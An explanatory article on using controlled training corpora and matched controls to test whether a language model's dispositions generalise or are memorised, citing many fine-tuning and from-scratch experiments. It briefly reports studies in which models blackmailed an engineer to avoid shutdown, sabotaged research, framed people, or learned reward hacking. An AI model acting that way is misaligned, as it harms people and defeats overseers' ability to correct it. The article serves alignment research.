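# Fully controlled training corpora for testing whether a language model's dispositions generalise or are memorised

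## What can be learned from knowing a model's training data

A controlled training corpus is language model training text whose relevant content the experimenter knows and can change. Researchers use such corpora to distinguish between two explanations for a model's good behaviour in a test. For example, a model that answers honestly may have acquired a general tendency towards honesty, or it may be reproducing patterns from training text that closely resembled the test.

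Suppose a tester asks a model to play a sales assistant and tells it that the shop will miss its monthly target without one more sale. A customer asks whether a heater has any known faults. It has one, and the model tells the customer about it. The answer is honest, but nobody outside the company that built the model can check whether its training data included hundreds of stories in which shop assistants tell the truth about faulty goods. If it did, the test is weak evidence about how the model would behave as a negotiator or a bookkeeper.

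Something similar happened with two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their developer, Anthropic, had found that its models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic then generated scenarios with a similar structure, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and trained both models on material of this kind. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. The tests covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes, so they are not direct evidence about lying to customers. The difficulty is the same, though, because an outsider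 with only the blackmail score could not have told whether the training had improved the model's behaviour broadly or only in similar scenarios.

### Dispositions, facts and skills

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as telling the truth even when lying would bring some benefit. It differs from knowing a fact or having a skill. A model might recite a company's rule against bribery and write an excellent business letter, yet still offer a bribe when its task rewards a quick deal. Testers can check a fact with a question and a skill with a graded exercise, but they can observe a disposition only where several courses of action are open. Saying that a model has a disposition therefore always involves a claim about situations nobody has tried. Memorisation, by contrast, is behaviour that depends on having seen the same or closely similar text in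 training. The next section covers formal measures of memorisation.

Training data can change whether a model follows rules without much changing how well it knows them. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had a model assign trading runs to crews in an invented shipping trade, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), first on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about the charter, and then on 8,192 worked assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the worked assignments (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew against the charter lowered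 that figure to 13%. Both versions of the model knew the charter's clauses about equally well and said they preferred rule-following to profit at similar rates, so questioning them on either would not have revealed the change.

A model's knowledge can also correlate with its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained experimental models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it intends Claude to have, and found that models that recalled the content better also tended to do better on the blackmail test. They took this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed the constitution as well as learned to recite it. That interpretation is reasonable, but the models also differed in how much of this text they had received, and more text could have raised both scores independently.

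### The stages of training and what outsiders can see

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to make it better at predicting the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled role as an assistant.

Midtraining continues the same kind of prediction as pretraining, but for a shorter time and on selected material. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, followed 500 billion tokens of web text with 50 billion tokens that included longer documents and multiple-choice questions. When the added documents describe how an AI should behave, the practice is called alignment midtraining.

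Supervised fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, including about 150,000 on safety. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

Post-training consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the training text is therefore the model's own output, which even a complete copy of the corpus would leave out. An investigator would also need the tasks, the grader and the outputs.

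Outsiders cannot directly inspect any of these stages for leading commercial models. The European Union's AI Act does require OpenAI to publish some information about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives only a one-sentence general description of the data, which mentions diverse datasets and a filtering process. The form that the Act requires, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), puts the quantity of text in the highest of three ranges, "More than 10 trillion tokens", and names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI also discloses that it used synthetic data, and that some of the models generating it may have produced examples for safety and evaluation. The form does not show whether those examples include honest sales assistants, and it does not divide the data by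 training stage. Some of the data dates from as late as 6 August 2026, so it could include a test published that July.

A developer can voluntarily disclose information that the form leaves out. On 9 September OpenAI amended its system card to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed after training, and how one honeypot test related to the training. A honeypot is a scenario that offers the model a tempting wrong action. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the value of the honeypot result as evidence of alignment. Clarifications like OpenAI's help, but readers have to take them on trust.

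Other developers are no more open. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the education site deeplearning.ai, lists the training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose, reported an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier, with training data among the most opaque areas. Part of that fall may come from stricter scoring, since the index made several of its indicators harder to satisfy in the same year. Publishing a model's weights, its finished parameters, does not reveal its training data. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights but score only 32 and 26 on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

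### Three kinds of experiment

Researchers who want to know what a model was trained on therefore have to design their studies to make this possible, and they do so in three ways.

Training from scratch gives the fullest knowledge, since the experimenter assembles the whole corpus and has every token on file. Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters this way, varying only the text about AI systems. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. An experimenter can still have every token on file without having read them all. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, and any relevant text it missed stayed in the corpus.

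Developers of open-data model families, such as OLMo 3, release the models with their training data and usually with checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. This gives experimenters a searchable record of training that someone else carried out. When a model gives an honest answer, an investigator can search the data for similar scenarios and compare checkpoints from before and after the model was trained on them. A close match shows that memorisation was possible, but not that the matching text produced the answer, because the investigator has not yet varied that text. A search for exact wording can also miss paraphrases.

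Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains an existing model further on generated articles, reports and similar texts, written as if a chosen claim were true. The experimenter knows the added text but may know nothing about the data the base model was trained on. The charter experiment used SDF on base models from the Gemma and GLM families. The researchers used AI to generate documents about the charter from a short specification, then mixed them in equal parts with replay data, ordinary pretraining text that helps a model keep its general abilities. The replay data and the example conversations for the next stage came from the published OLMo 3 data. The researchers made up the trade, its place names and its rules so that these were unlikely to have appeared in the base models' training data. This works better for the rules than for the motives behind them. Baines and colleagues concede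 that ideas of fairness and profit were already present in the base models, and that different base models had different leanings. Kutasov and colleagues could rely on dates instead. Their base models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the published account cannot have been in the pretraining data.

### The matched control

The comparison that supports a causal claim is the same in all three settings. The experimenter needs two models that differ only in the chosen text, and the one without that text is the matched control. (For an open-data family, this means taking a released checkpoint and continuing its training with and without the text.) Write *B*(*D*) for the rate at which a model trained on corpus *D* shows some behaviour, and *T* for the chosen text. The effect of the text is then

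*B*(*D* + *T*) − *B*(*D*),

provided that everything else about the training is equal. A tester with one finished model has a single measurement and nothing to subtract from it. Its honesty could come from the pretraining data, the fine-tuning examples, the grader or the wording of the question, and further tests of the same model will describe the behaviour more fully without isolating its source. With a matched control, those other causes are present on both sides and cancel out. What remains is the text, along with whatever chance variation the training introduces.

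Tice and colleagues measured how often their models chose the misaligned of two actions in a described situation. The model trained only on ordinary web text did so 45% of the time. Adding synthetic stories of well-behaved AI to the training data lowered the rate to 9%. Both figures are for questions whose scenarios also appeared in the stories.

That subtraction establishes a cause, but to find out whether the model learned a disposition or a set of familiar answers, the experimenter has to repeat it on tests that differ from the training text by varying degrees in topic, format or stakes. The same researchers held back a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, for which they had generated no documents. On these questions, the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, almost as large an effect as on the questions they matched. The documents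 about badly behaved AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the questions they matched but left it at 40% on the textbook questions. Only the first effect extended to the textbook questions, which differed modestly from the training text because they kept the two-option format and the general subject of AI safety.

Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 show why the far test matters to a developer. Kutasov and colleagues trained one version on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the blackmail evaluation, with good, carefully reasoned responses, and misbehaviour on the evaluation fell from 22% to about 1%. They trained another on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised a human facing an ethical dilemma. This version improved by the same amount on the evaluation but did better than the first on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, a difference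 that the near test alone would have missed.

It is hard to keep "everything else equal" in practice. A control model that skips the extra documents also gets less training, so a difference could come from the amount of text rather than its content. Baines and colleagues dealt with this by training their control on the same number of tokens of unrelated documents. Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of fictional stories about admirable AIs against a baseline that skipped the document stage, so their comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Results can also differ by chance, because training depends on random choices, such as the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and two runs on identical text with different seeds can produce somewhat different models. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one seed per model, and the charter experiment also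 mostly used one. The choice of seed is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points, but it might explain a gap of 6.

The measured effect also depends on the training recipe. Tice and colleagues put all four models through identical post-training. Before this step, the model given stories of badly behaved AI was more misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text, but afterwards it was less misaligned.

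Controlling the training data this fully makes experiments less realistic. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took roughly 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, and at that size Tice and colleagues could not test long tasks or the use of software tools, so they relied on two-option questions. Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million documents they added, and such text may be more uniform and more explicit about its lesson than most of what people write. Tice and colleagues also used no reinforcement learning in post-training. Baines and colleagues used a tenth of the tokens in OLMo 3's post-training, and they warn that their methods may not match those of frontier companies, which a later section discusses. These simplifications can change the result. In a version of the charter experiment with a Gemma 4 model, the charter documents raised rule-following by 34% when supervised fine-tuning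 came afterwards, but by only 8% when the researchers instead used reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

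## Stating what memorisation and generalisation would each predict

After comparing a model with its matched control on near and far tests, an experimenter still has to interpret the pattern of effects. A good test result has at least four possible explanations. The model may be recalling similar text, or it may have a habit tied to one topic or format. It may have a general disposition. Or it may have learned the rule and follow it when that is easy, but have no tendency to follow it when that means giving something up. Each explanation predicts different results, and the experimenter should write these predictions down before training any model.

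If the model has had further training on 500 stories like the one about the honest sales assistant, the faulty heater scenario is a near test. In a far test, the model is a bookkeeper preparing a loan application in which nobody would notice an overstated figure. The experimenter can attach a loss to honesty in either test, such as a missed sales target or a refused loan, so the loss can vary independently of the test's distance from the training stories.

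### Four explanations of a good result

If the model is recalling the stories, it should do well on near tests but no better than the matched control when the scene no longer resembles them. The cost of honesty should make little difference by itself. If the stories included an honest assistant and a missed sales target, the model can reproduce that too, but it will be no more honest than the control about the loan. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) deliberately produced this pattern with exam-style questions. They put 50 questions from each of five benchmarks into the training data, held back another 950 from each, and changed the training objective in steps to increase the pressure to memorise. Accuracy on the questions in the training data rose for all six models. For the largest, it rose by about 21 percentage points on average over the full range, while accuracy on the held-back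 questions stayed largely unchanged. These questions have correct answers, so the study does not measure dispositions, but recall of honest stories should similarly help only on tests that resemble them.

A habit can carry over to new topics and wording where recall of the training text would fail. A model with a habit of listing defects whenever goods are for sale will be honest about a boat or a second-hand piano, even in new wording and under pressure to sell. It will still overstate the figures on the loan application, where nothing is for sale. The format of a task can limit a habit in the same way. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning influenced chat replies well but tended to fail with agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. A test that changes the topic but keeps the format cannot detect this limit, so the two-option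 textbook questions that Tice and colleagues used do not rule out a habit. If the model has learned a habit, the trained behaviour should drop suddenly when one particular feature of the training text is removed, and finding that feature requires changing one thing at a time.

If a model has learned a general disposition, the effect should appear on both near and far tests, in several formats, and in cases where honesty puts the model at a disadvantage. The effect may weaken somewhat as the tests get more distant or the disadvantage grows. There is no standard threshold for how much weakening is too much, but an experimenter can at least make the prediction falsifiable by setting one in advance, for example by saying that an effect below 15 points on the far test will count against a disposition.

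Knowledge of a rule is the explanation most easily mistaken for a disposition to follow it. A model that knows people expect honest disclosure can provide it in a shop, a bank or a laboratory as long as it has no reason to do otherwise, so tests in settings far from training cannot by themselves show that it lacks the disposition. Tests that give the model a reason not to disclose can show this. In the charter experiment, tests of this kind separated two versions of a model that knew the rules about equally well.

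What a model says about a rule may also be a poor guide to how it later behaves. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added documents to midtraining that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score, as acceptable. They hoped the models could then learn to reward hack without becoming misaligned in other ways. The models described reward hacking favourably, but still became broadly misaligned when reinforcement learning taught them to do it. Prompts that framed reward hacking as acceptable during reinforcement learning did prevent this. The LessWrong post *learning new facts can change llm behaviour* describes a milder case. A model was easily convinced that AIs are moral persons, which changed its answers to value-laden questions in some contexts but had little effect in others.

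Distinguishing the four explanations therefore requires several kinds of test item. Items with new wording on the same topic separate recall from habit, and items with new topics and formats separate habit from a disposition. Detecting mere knowledge of the rule requires versions of these items in which following it has a disadvantage, along with direct questions to check that the model has learned the rule. A model may also fit more than one explanation, for instance by recalling the shop stories closely and having a weak general tendency towards honesty.

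### Counterfactual memorisation

There is a formal measure of memorisation that uses the same with-and-without comparison as the matched control. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a training text *x* as expected performance on *x* over models trained with it, minus expected performance on *x* over models trained without it:

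mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* in *S*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* not in *S*]

Here *S* is a random subset of the full dataset, and *A*(*S*) is the model that the training procedure *A* produces from that subset. *M* is a measure of performance, in the paper the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. E is an average over the choice of subset and the randomness of training. If models that saw a document predict 90% of its tokens correctly and models that did not see it predict 40%, the score is 0.5.

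To estimate these scores, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters for each of three datasets. They trained each model on a random quarter of roughly 2.1 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could score every document using the same 400 models. In a collection of news articles, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a school suspending a student scored 0.28, and two almost identical articles about stock options each scored less than 0.04.

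The stock-option articles scored low because a model trained without one of them can learn the same wording from its near-copies. Zhang and colleagues wanted this result because they were trying to separate memory of rare details from familiarity with common text, but it is a problem for studying dispositions. If the 500 shop stories are much alike, removing one leaves 499 others with the same lesson, so each story may score close to zero whether the model has become honest in general or has only learned how such stories go. A high score would not settle the matter either, because a model could know an unusual story word for word and also be honest on the loan application. Neither score shows how the model behaves in other situations, since it measures only how well the model predicts a document's own wording.

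Zhang and colleagues also define counterfactual influence, which measures how training on one text changes the model's performance on another. This is closer to what is needed, but it covers only one training text at a time. To study a disposition, the experimenter has to remove all the relevant text, as with a matched control, and calculate *B*(*D* + *T*) − *B*(*D*) separately for tests at each distance *d* from that text. If the model is recalling the text, the difference should be large for small *d* and close to zero beyond that. If the model has learned a general disposition, the difference should stay well above zero as *d* grows.

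Removing the text as a block also requires only one treated model and one control for each seed. Scoring individual documents requires many more models, and researchers are still looking for ways to avoid training so many. For example, *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the 2021 definition and proposes a more efficient measure.

### A worked example with invented figures

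All the figures in this example are invented. An experimenter trains one model on the shop stories and a matched control on the same amount of unrelated text, then gives both models three tests of 400 items each. The near test is about shop assistants and faulty goods, the middle test is about a letting agent showing a damp flat, and the far test is about the loan application. The table gives the percentage of honest answers for each model, and what a model that had only memorised the stories might score.

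| | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the stories | 92% | 80% | 61% |
| Matched control | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Effect of the stories | 72 points | 58 points | 40 points |
| Memorising model | 92% | 30% | 22% |
| Effect for the memorising model | 72 points | 8 points | 1 point |

The near test cannot distinguish the two models because both show a 72-point effect. On the far test, the first model keeps more than half of that effect, while the memorising model keeps almost none.

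Each percentage comes from a sample of possible items, so the far effect of 40 points has some sampling error. With 400 items per model, its standard error is

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 400 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 400) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 34 to 46 points. The same calculation for the memorising model gives an interval from about −5 to 7 points, so this test could not exclude a small real effect.

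The formula assumes that the items are independent. If the experimenter wrote only 40 loan scenarios and reworded each ten times, the 400 answers could provide little more information than 40. In the worst case, the interval around 40 points would widen from 6 points on each side to about 20.

Even a perfect set of items doesn't capture variation between training runs. All the answers come from one treated model and one control, so asking more questions measures those two models more precisely but doesn't show what another run on the same text would have produced. Suppose the experimenter trains five pairs of models with different seeds and finds far effects of 22, 35, 40, 47 and 56 points. The average is still 40, but the standard deviation is about 13 points, when sampling of items alone would produce about 3. A 95% interval for the average based on the five pairs runs from about 24 to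 56 points. Someone who had trained only the first pair and tested it on 40,000 items would have reported an effect of 22 points with a very narrow interval.

The far average can also hide the difference between having a disposition and knowing the rule. Suppose honesty has no downside in half of the 400 far items and means losing the loan in the other half. The treated model might be honest in 90% of the first half and 32% of the second, which still averages 61%. If the control scores 30% and 12%, the stories raise honesty by 60 points where it has no downside and by only 20 where it means losing the loan. An experimenter interested in honesty under pressure should report the 20-point effect separately.

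### Distance in two studies of fine-tuning

Two studies with known fine-tuning data show how effects can spread beyond the training topic. Researchers had already found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code makes it misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) asked whether much more ordinary data could have similarly broad effects.

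They wrote 200 questions about economics and prepared three sets of answers in dry academic prose, one leaning right, one leaning left and one balanced. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses the efficiency costs of taxing capital and the left-leaning one stresses the concentration of wealth. They used keyword filters and manual review to keep other topics out. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and tested it with 500 prompts on various subjects. A language model scored each response from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The following table shows the change in score from the original GPT-4.1, so a negative number is a shift to the right.

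| Subject of the test questions | Right-leaning training | Left-leaning training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, new questions | −0.23 | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

Recall of the training answers cannot easily explain shifts on criminal justice or cultural taste, or some of the more extreme results. When the models were asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", a judge model classed 28% of the right-leaning model's answers as extreme, and none of the answers from the original model or the one with balanced training.

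The balanced model is the better control, because it was also fine-tuned on academic economics. Compared with that model, right-leaning training moved answers by 0.19 on economics, 0.21 on criminal justice and 0.11 on cultural taste. Left-leaning training moved them by 0.30, 0.31 and 0.22. The effect was therefore no weaker on criminal justice than on economics, but it was between a quarter and a half smaller on cultural taste.

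The choice of control mattered even more when Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 3, a smaller model with 12 billion parameters. The balanced answers moved the model 0.060 to the right of its starting point, further than the right-leaning answers, which moved it 0.039. On this measure, the slant of the right-leaning answers did not push the model rightwards, though without the balanced control their effect would have looked like a small version of the GPT-4.1 result. A forced choice between two options gave a more expected result, with the right-leaning model picking the left-wing option 21% of the time, against 32% for the balanced model and 39% for the original.

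A similar problem appears in Terry's *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). Terry fine-tuned one model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers moved far from the base model's, but they usually resembled each other. Comparing either model only with the base model would have suggested that team preferences carry over to politics, but most of the change did not depend on which teams the model preferred.

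Broad shifts can also come from style or word associations rather than political views. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the same right-leaning answers in the friendly tone of a chat assistant, the shift on criminal justice shrank from 0.32 to 0.11, which means that much of it depended on style. In another experiment, they trained a model on accurate food-safety advice in the tone of a wellness magazine. On a scale from scientific to credulous, its answers shifted towards credulous by 0.47 on new food-safety questions and by 0.27 on questions about hobbies and games, a negative control where no shift should occur. The score probably reflected the magazine's tone as well as any change in how the model treated evidence. Left-leaning economics training also made GPT-4.1 less likely to choose right over left in questions about physical directions (36%, down from 45%), which suggests that some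 of the generalisation followed word associations.

The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 five of the training answers in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. With right-leaning examples, this reproduced almost all of the shift on economics, so that near effect required no lasting change in the model. On criminal justice, the prompted model moved slightly left, while the fine-tuned model moved strongly right. But with left-leaning examples, prompting reproduced most of the shifts on distant subjects too. A broad effect may therefore draw on associations between opinions that the model already had, and isn't by itself evidence that training has created a new disposition.

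Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers and then behaves like that person elsewhere. That would explain why an academic tone matters, but they concede that they do not know the mechanism. They appear to have trained only one model on each dataset, and the confidence intervals, which come from resampling prompts, do not cover the variation between runs described above. This matters little for the 0.32 shift on criminal justice but much more for the 0.021 gap between the two Gemma models.

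*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes clearer cases of shifts that weaken with distance from the training topic. In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations, then tested them with direct political questions, broader questions about their view of the world, and a task that could reveal gender bias. The political shift shrank as the questions moved further in meaning from the training topic, but the training still influenced behaviour on the task. In the second experiment, they used SDF to teach models claims about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. This changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on tasks.

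The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on beliefs presented as facts. The second result fits the explanation that the model gained knowledge without a tendency to act on it. Comparing the two experiments gives weaker evidence, because they differ in subject as well as in the kind of training text. A better test would present the same political content once as conversations and once as documents.

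These results make it difficult to judge by intuition alone how far each test is from the training data. Criminal justice and economics may be close for a language model, even though they look like distant topics, because people's opinions on the two go together in much ordinary writing. A test can also be near in one respect and far in another. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026), models trained to find the shortest path on a map coped well with unfamiliar maps but consistently failed on longer routes. An average over both kinds of test would have hidden this difference. For dispositions, it is safer to report results for changes of topic, format and stakes separately, and to rank the tests by distance before seeing any results, so that an experimenter can't label whichever tests the model passed as "far".

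### Matching the question to the experiment

The three kinds of experiment answer different questions and need very different amounts of compute. Training from scratch needs the most, whereas Graham and colleagues trained 16 small sets of additional parameters for Gemma 3 in about 1.3 GPU-hours. Because this took so little compute, they could easily have added five or ten seeds for each dataset.

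SDF takes much less compute. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained 25 models, each on 10,000 generated documents about a single false fact. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used about 8,000 documents to teach a model a preference for one animal, and trained three versions for each animal and base model that differed only in the seed. More experimenters could repeat their training with different seeds. A drawback of SDF is that the model has already formed many associations before it sees the added text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* acknowledges that SDF is not pretraining, but takes the view that it can approximate the effect of adding the same data earlier.

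With an open-data family, only a causal comparison requires new training.

| Question | Suitable experiment | What the experimenter knows | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a certain kind of text, present from early in training, produce the disposition? | Training from scratch | The whole corpus | About 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for each model of 6.9 billion parameters | Small models and few seeds |
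| Had the model seen text like this test, and did its behaviour change afterwards? | Open-data model family | The released corpus and the checkpoints | Searches and tests, plus further training for a causal comparison | A matching text may not be the cause, and searches can miss paraphrases |
| Does adding a certain claim or rule change how an existing model acts? | Synthetic document fine-tuning | The added text | Roughly 8,000 to 10,000 documents for each claim, and one training run per seed | Unknown earlier data, and the model may repeat the claim without acting on it |

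## Training models from scratch on designed text

Researchers have trained informative models from scratch in fewer than 20,000 GPU-hours, using invented biographies, children's stories or a few thousand strings of meaningless symbols. If the experimenters wrote the rule that generates the text, they can calculate how a model that had learned only the rule would score. No such calculation exists for honesty, and testing for it takes a larger model and more realistic text.

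### An artificial grammar

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on an invented language of 250 tokens, divided into five categories of 50 labelled M, N, P, Q and U. An N token always comes straight after an M token, and a Q token straight after a P token. U tokens are filler. Any M can go with any N and any P with any Q, so the language permits 5,000 pairs. The corpus has 10,000 sequences of five tokens. Half contain only filler, and the other half contain one pair each, with every pair occurring exactly once.

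Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the sequences and kept 10% for testing. The pairs in the test sequences therefore never occur in training, but their tokens do, and each M token appears with about 40 of its 50 possible partners. A model that has grouped the tokens into categories has a basis for predicting the unseen pairs, which a model that has only stored pairs lacks.

The score for each test sequence was the total probability that the model gave to all the N tokens after an M token, or to all the Q tokens after a P token. An untrained model would score about 0.2. All three models approached 1, the middle-sized one after about 1,000 training steps. But this score is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because it counts all 50 N tokens, including the 40 or so that had followed that M token in training. A model that had only memorised those pairs could score 1 by putting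 all its probability on those 40 or so tokens.

They also tested the models on tokens that do not exist. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Wang and colleagues took 200 evenly spaced points on the line between the centre of the M tokens and the centre of the P tokens, and gave each point to the model as if it were a token. The model predicted N tokens for points near the M centre and Q tokens for points near the P centre, and its predictions changed smoothly in between. This pattern had appeared by step 300 in the largest model. Stored pairs cannot easily explain it, since no training sequence contained these points. After hundreds of thousands more steps, the pattern in the largest model broke down. Eventually the model gave N tokens little probability even at the centre of the M tokens, though it still predicted them when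 given real M tokens.

A second study gives a cleaner measure. Its language has 60 tokens in six categories of ten. A sentence has one token from each of A, B, C, D and E, in that order, with a U token at the beginning or the end. Wang and colleagues trained models on 50,000 of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations and tested them on 5,000 others. They measured how many bits of information the model needed to encode a sentence *x*:

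*I*(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives the sentence. A model that has learned nothing gives all 60 tokens equal probability in each of the six positions, so each sentence takes 6 × log₂ 60 ≈ 35.44 bits. A model that has learned the grammar, but not which sentences were in the training data, gives all 2 × 10⁶ permitted sentences equal probability, so each takes log₂(2 × 10⁶) ≈ 20.93 bits. If training sentences average fewer bits than that, the model must have memorised something about those particular sentences.

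In all three models, the figures for familiar and new sentences at first fell together towards 20.93 bits. The smallest model then stayed near that level. In the largest, the figure for familiar sentences fell below it and the figure for new ones rose well above it. By the end of training, the largest model assigned almost every sampled familiar sentence a higher probability than the new ones. The results held across three seeds.

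Wang and colleagues conclude that these models generalise first and memorise later, which contradicts an earlier proposal that models start to generalise only once they have no capacity left to memorise. However, their corpus strongly favours generalising first. Learning the grammar saves 14.51 bits per sentence, whereas knowing exactly which half of the combinations were in the training data would save only one more, reducing log₂ 10⁶ ≈ 19.93 bits to 18.93. Repetition also matters. The models in the second study saw each training sentence about 128 times, and the larger ones in the first study saw each sequence about 4,000 times. Even so, the same corpus produced a generalising model or a memorising one depending on the model's size and the length of training, so an experimenter who tests only the finished model could miss a disposition that it had earlier and then lost.

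### Invented biographies

A model can also store a text without being able to use the information in it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, introduced in *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work, all drawn at random and independently, except that the city of work depends on the employer. One sample biography, of Anya Briar Forger, gives her details in separate sentences: 2 October 1996, Princeton, MIT, Communications, Meta Platforms and Menlo Park.

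*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) explains why the biography corpus is useful to researchers who adapt it. No fact in the corpus follows from any other, so a correct answer shows recall rather than reasoning. The model trains on everyone's biography, then on questions and answers about some of the people, and is tested on questions about the rest.

The result depends on how the biographies are worded. A companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), reports that a model trained on one biography per person answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies that gave the same facts in different words and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose above 96.6%. This variation is easy to produce because the corpus has 50 sentence templates for each attribute. According to *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), that allows 50⁶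 × 6! biographies per person, or about 11 trillion.

Mixing the questions into pretraining made the wording less important, and accuracy exceeded 85% even with one biography per person. The companion paper compares this to studying to pass a test, because the model first learns the facts from the questions.

These experiments concern facts, so they can only suggest what would happen with a disposition. In an experiment on honesty, if the 500 shop stories all had the same plot and phrasing, a model might reproduce them well but be no more honest than its control about the loan application. The experimenter could then conclude that training on stories does not make a model more honest, when more varied stories would have worked.

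### Invented categories in children's stories

A rule about a category is closer to a disposition than a single fact is, because it applies to cases that the training text never mentions. It may also have exceptions. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) invented two such rules: valins, a kind of person, are poor, and pezzdens, a kind of vehicle, are fast. They planted stories about valins and pezzdens in TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, at one for every 100 training samples. They filtered words such as "fast" and "faster" out of the ordinary stories, then trained models of 68 million parameters from scratch.

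GPT-4o mini wrote four kinds of planted story. Repetition stories state the rule plainly. Stories about individuals describe several named valins who differ in height or eye colour but are all poor. Exception stories include a valin who is not poor, without explaining why. Context stories include a circumstance that makes the rule more or less true, such as a flood that leaves the valins poor or a prize that makes them better off. Mun and colleagues trained models on each kind alone, on a random mixture of all four, and on all four ordered from easy to hard.

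The tests measure how strongly the model expects the word "poor" after different openings. For an opening *x*, the score is

*G*(*x*) = log *p*(poor | *x*) − log *p*(*w* | *x*),

where *w* is the word that the model considers most likely to come next. The score is zero if that word is "poor" and negative otherwise. Scores for a model that has learned the rule and knows when it applies should fall in this order:

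1. "The valins with no money are" (a strengthening context)
2. "The valins are" (the plain rule)
3. "The short valins are" (an irrelevant detail), which should score about the same as the plain rule
4. "The valins with a lot of money are" (a weakening context)
5. "The rich valins are" (a contradiction)

Mun and colleagues test memorisation with the plain rule, generalisation with the irrelevant detail and the contradiction, and flexibility with the two contexts. They define memorisation as knowing the basic statement, whether or not that exact sentence was in the training data. The pass rate is the share of neighbouring pairs in the list that come out in the right order.

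| Planted stories | All four comparisons | Plain rule at least about as high as irrelevant detail | Weakening context above contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 51% | 62% | 13% |
| Easy to hard | 49% | 46% | 9% |
| Context | 49% | 35% | 9% |
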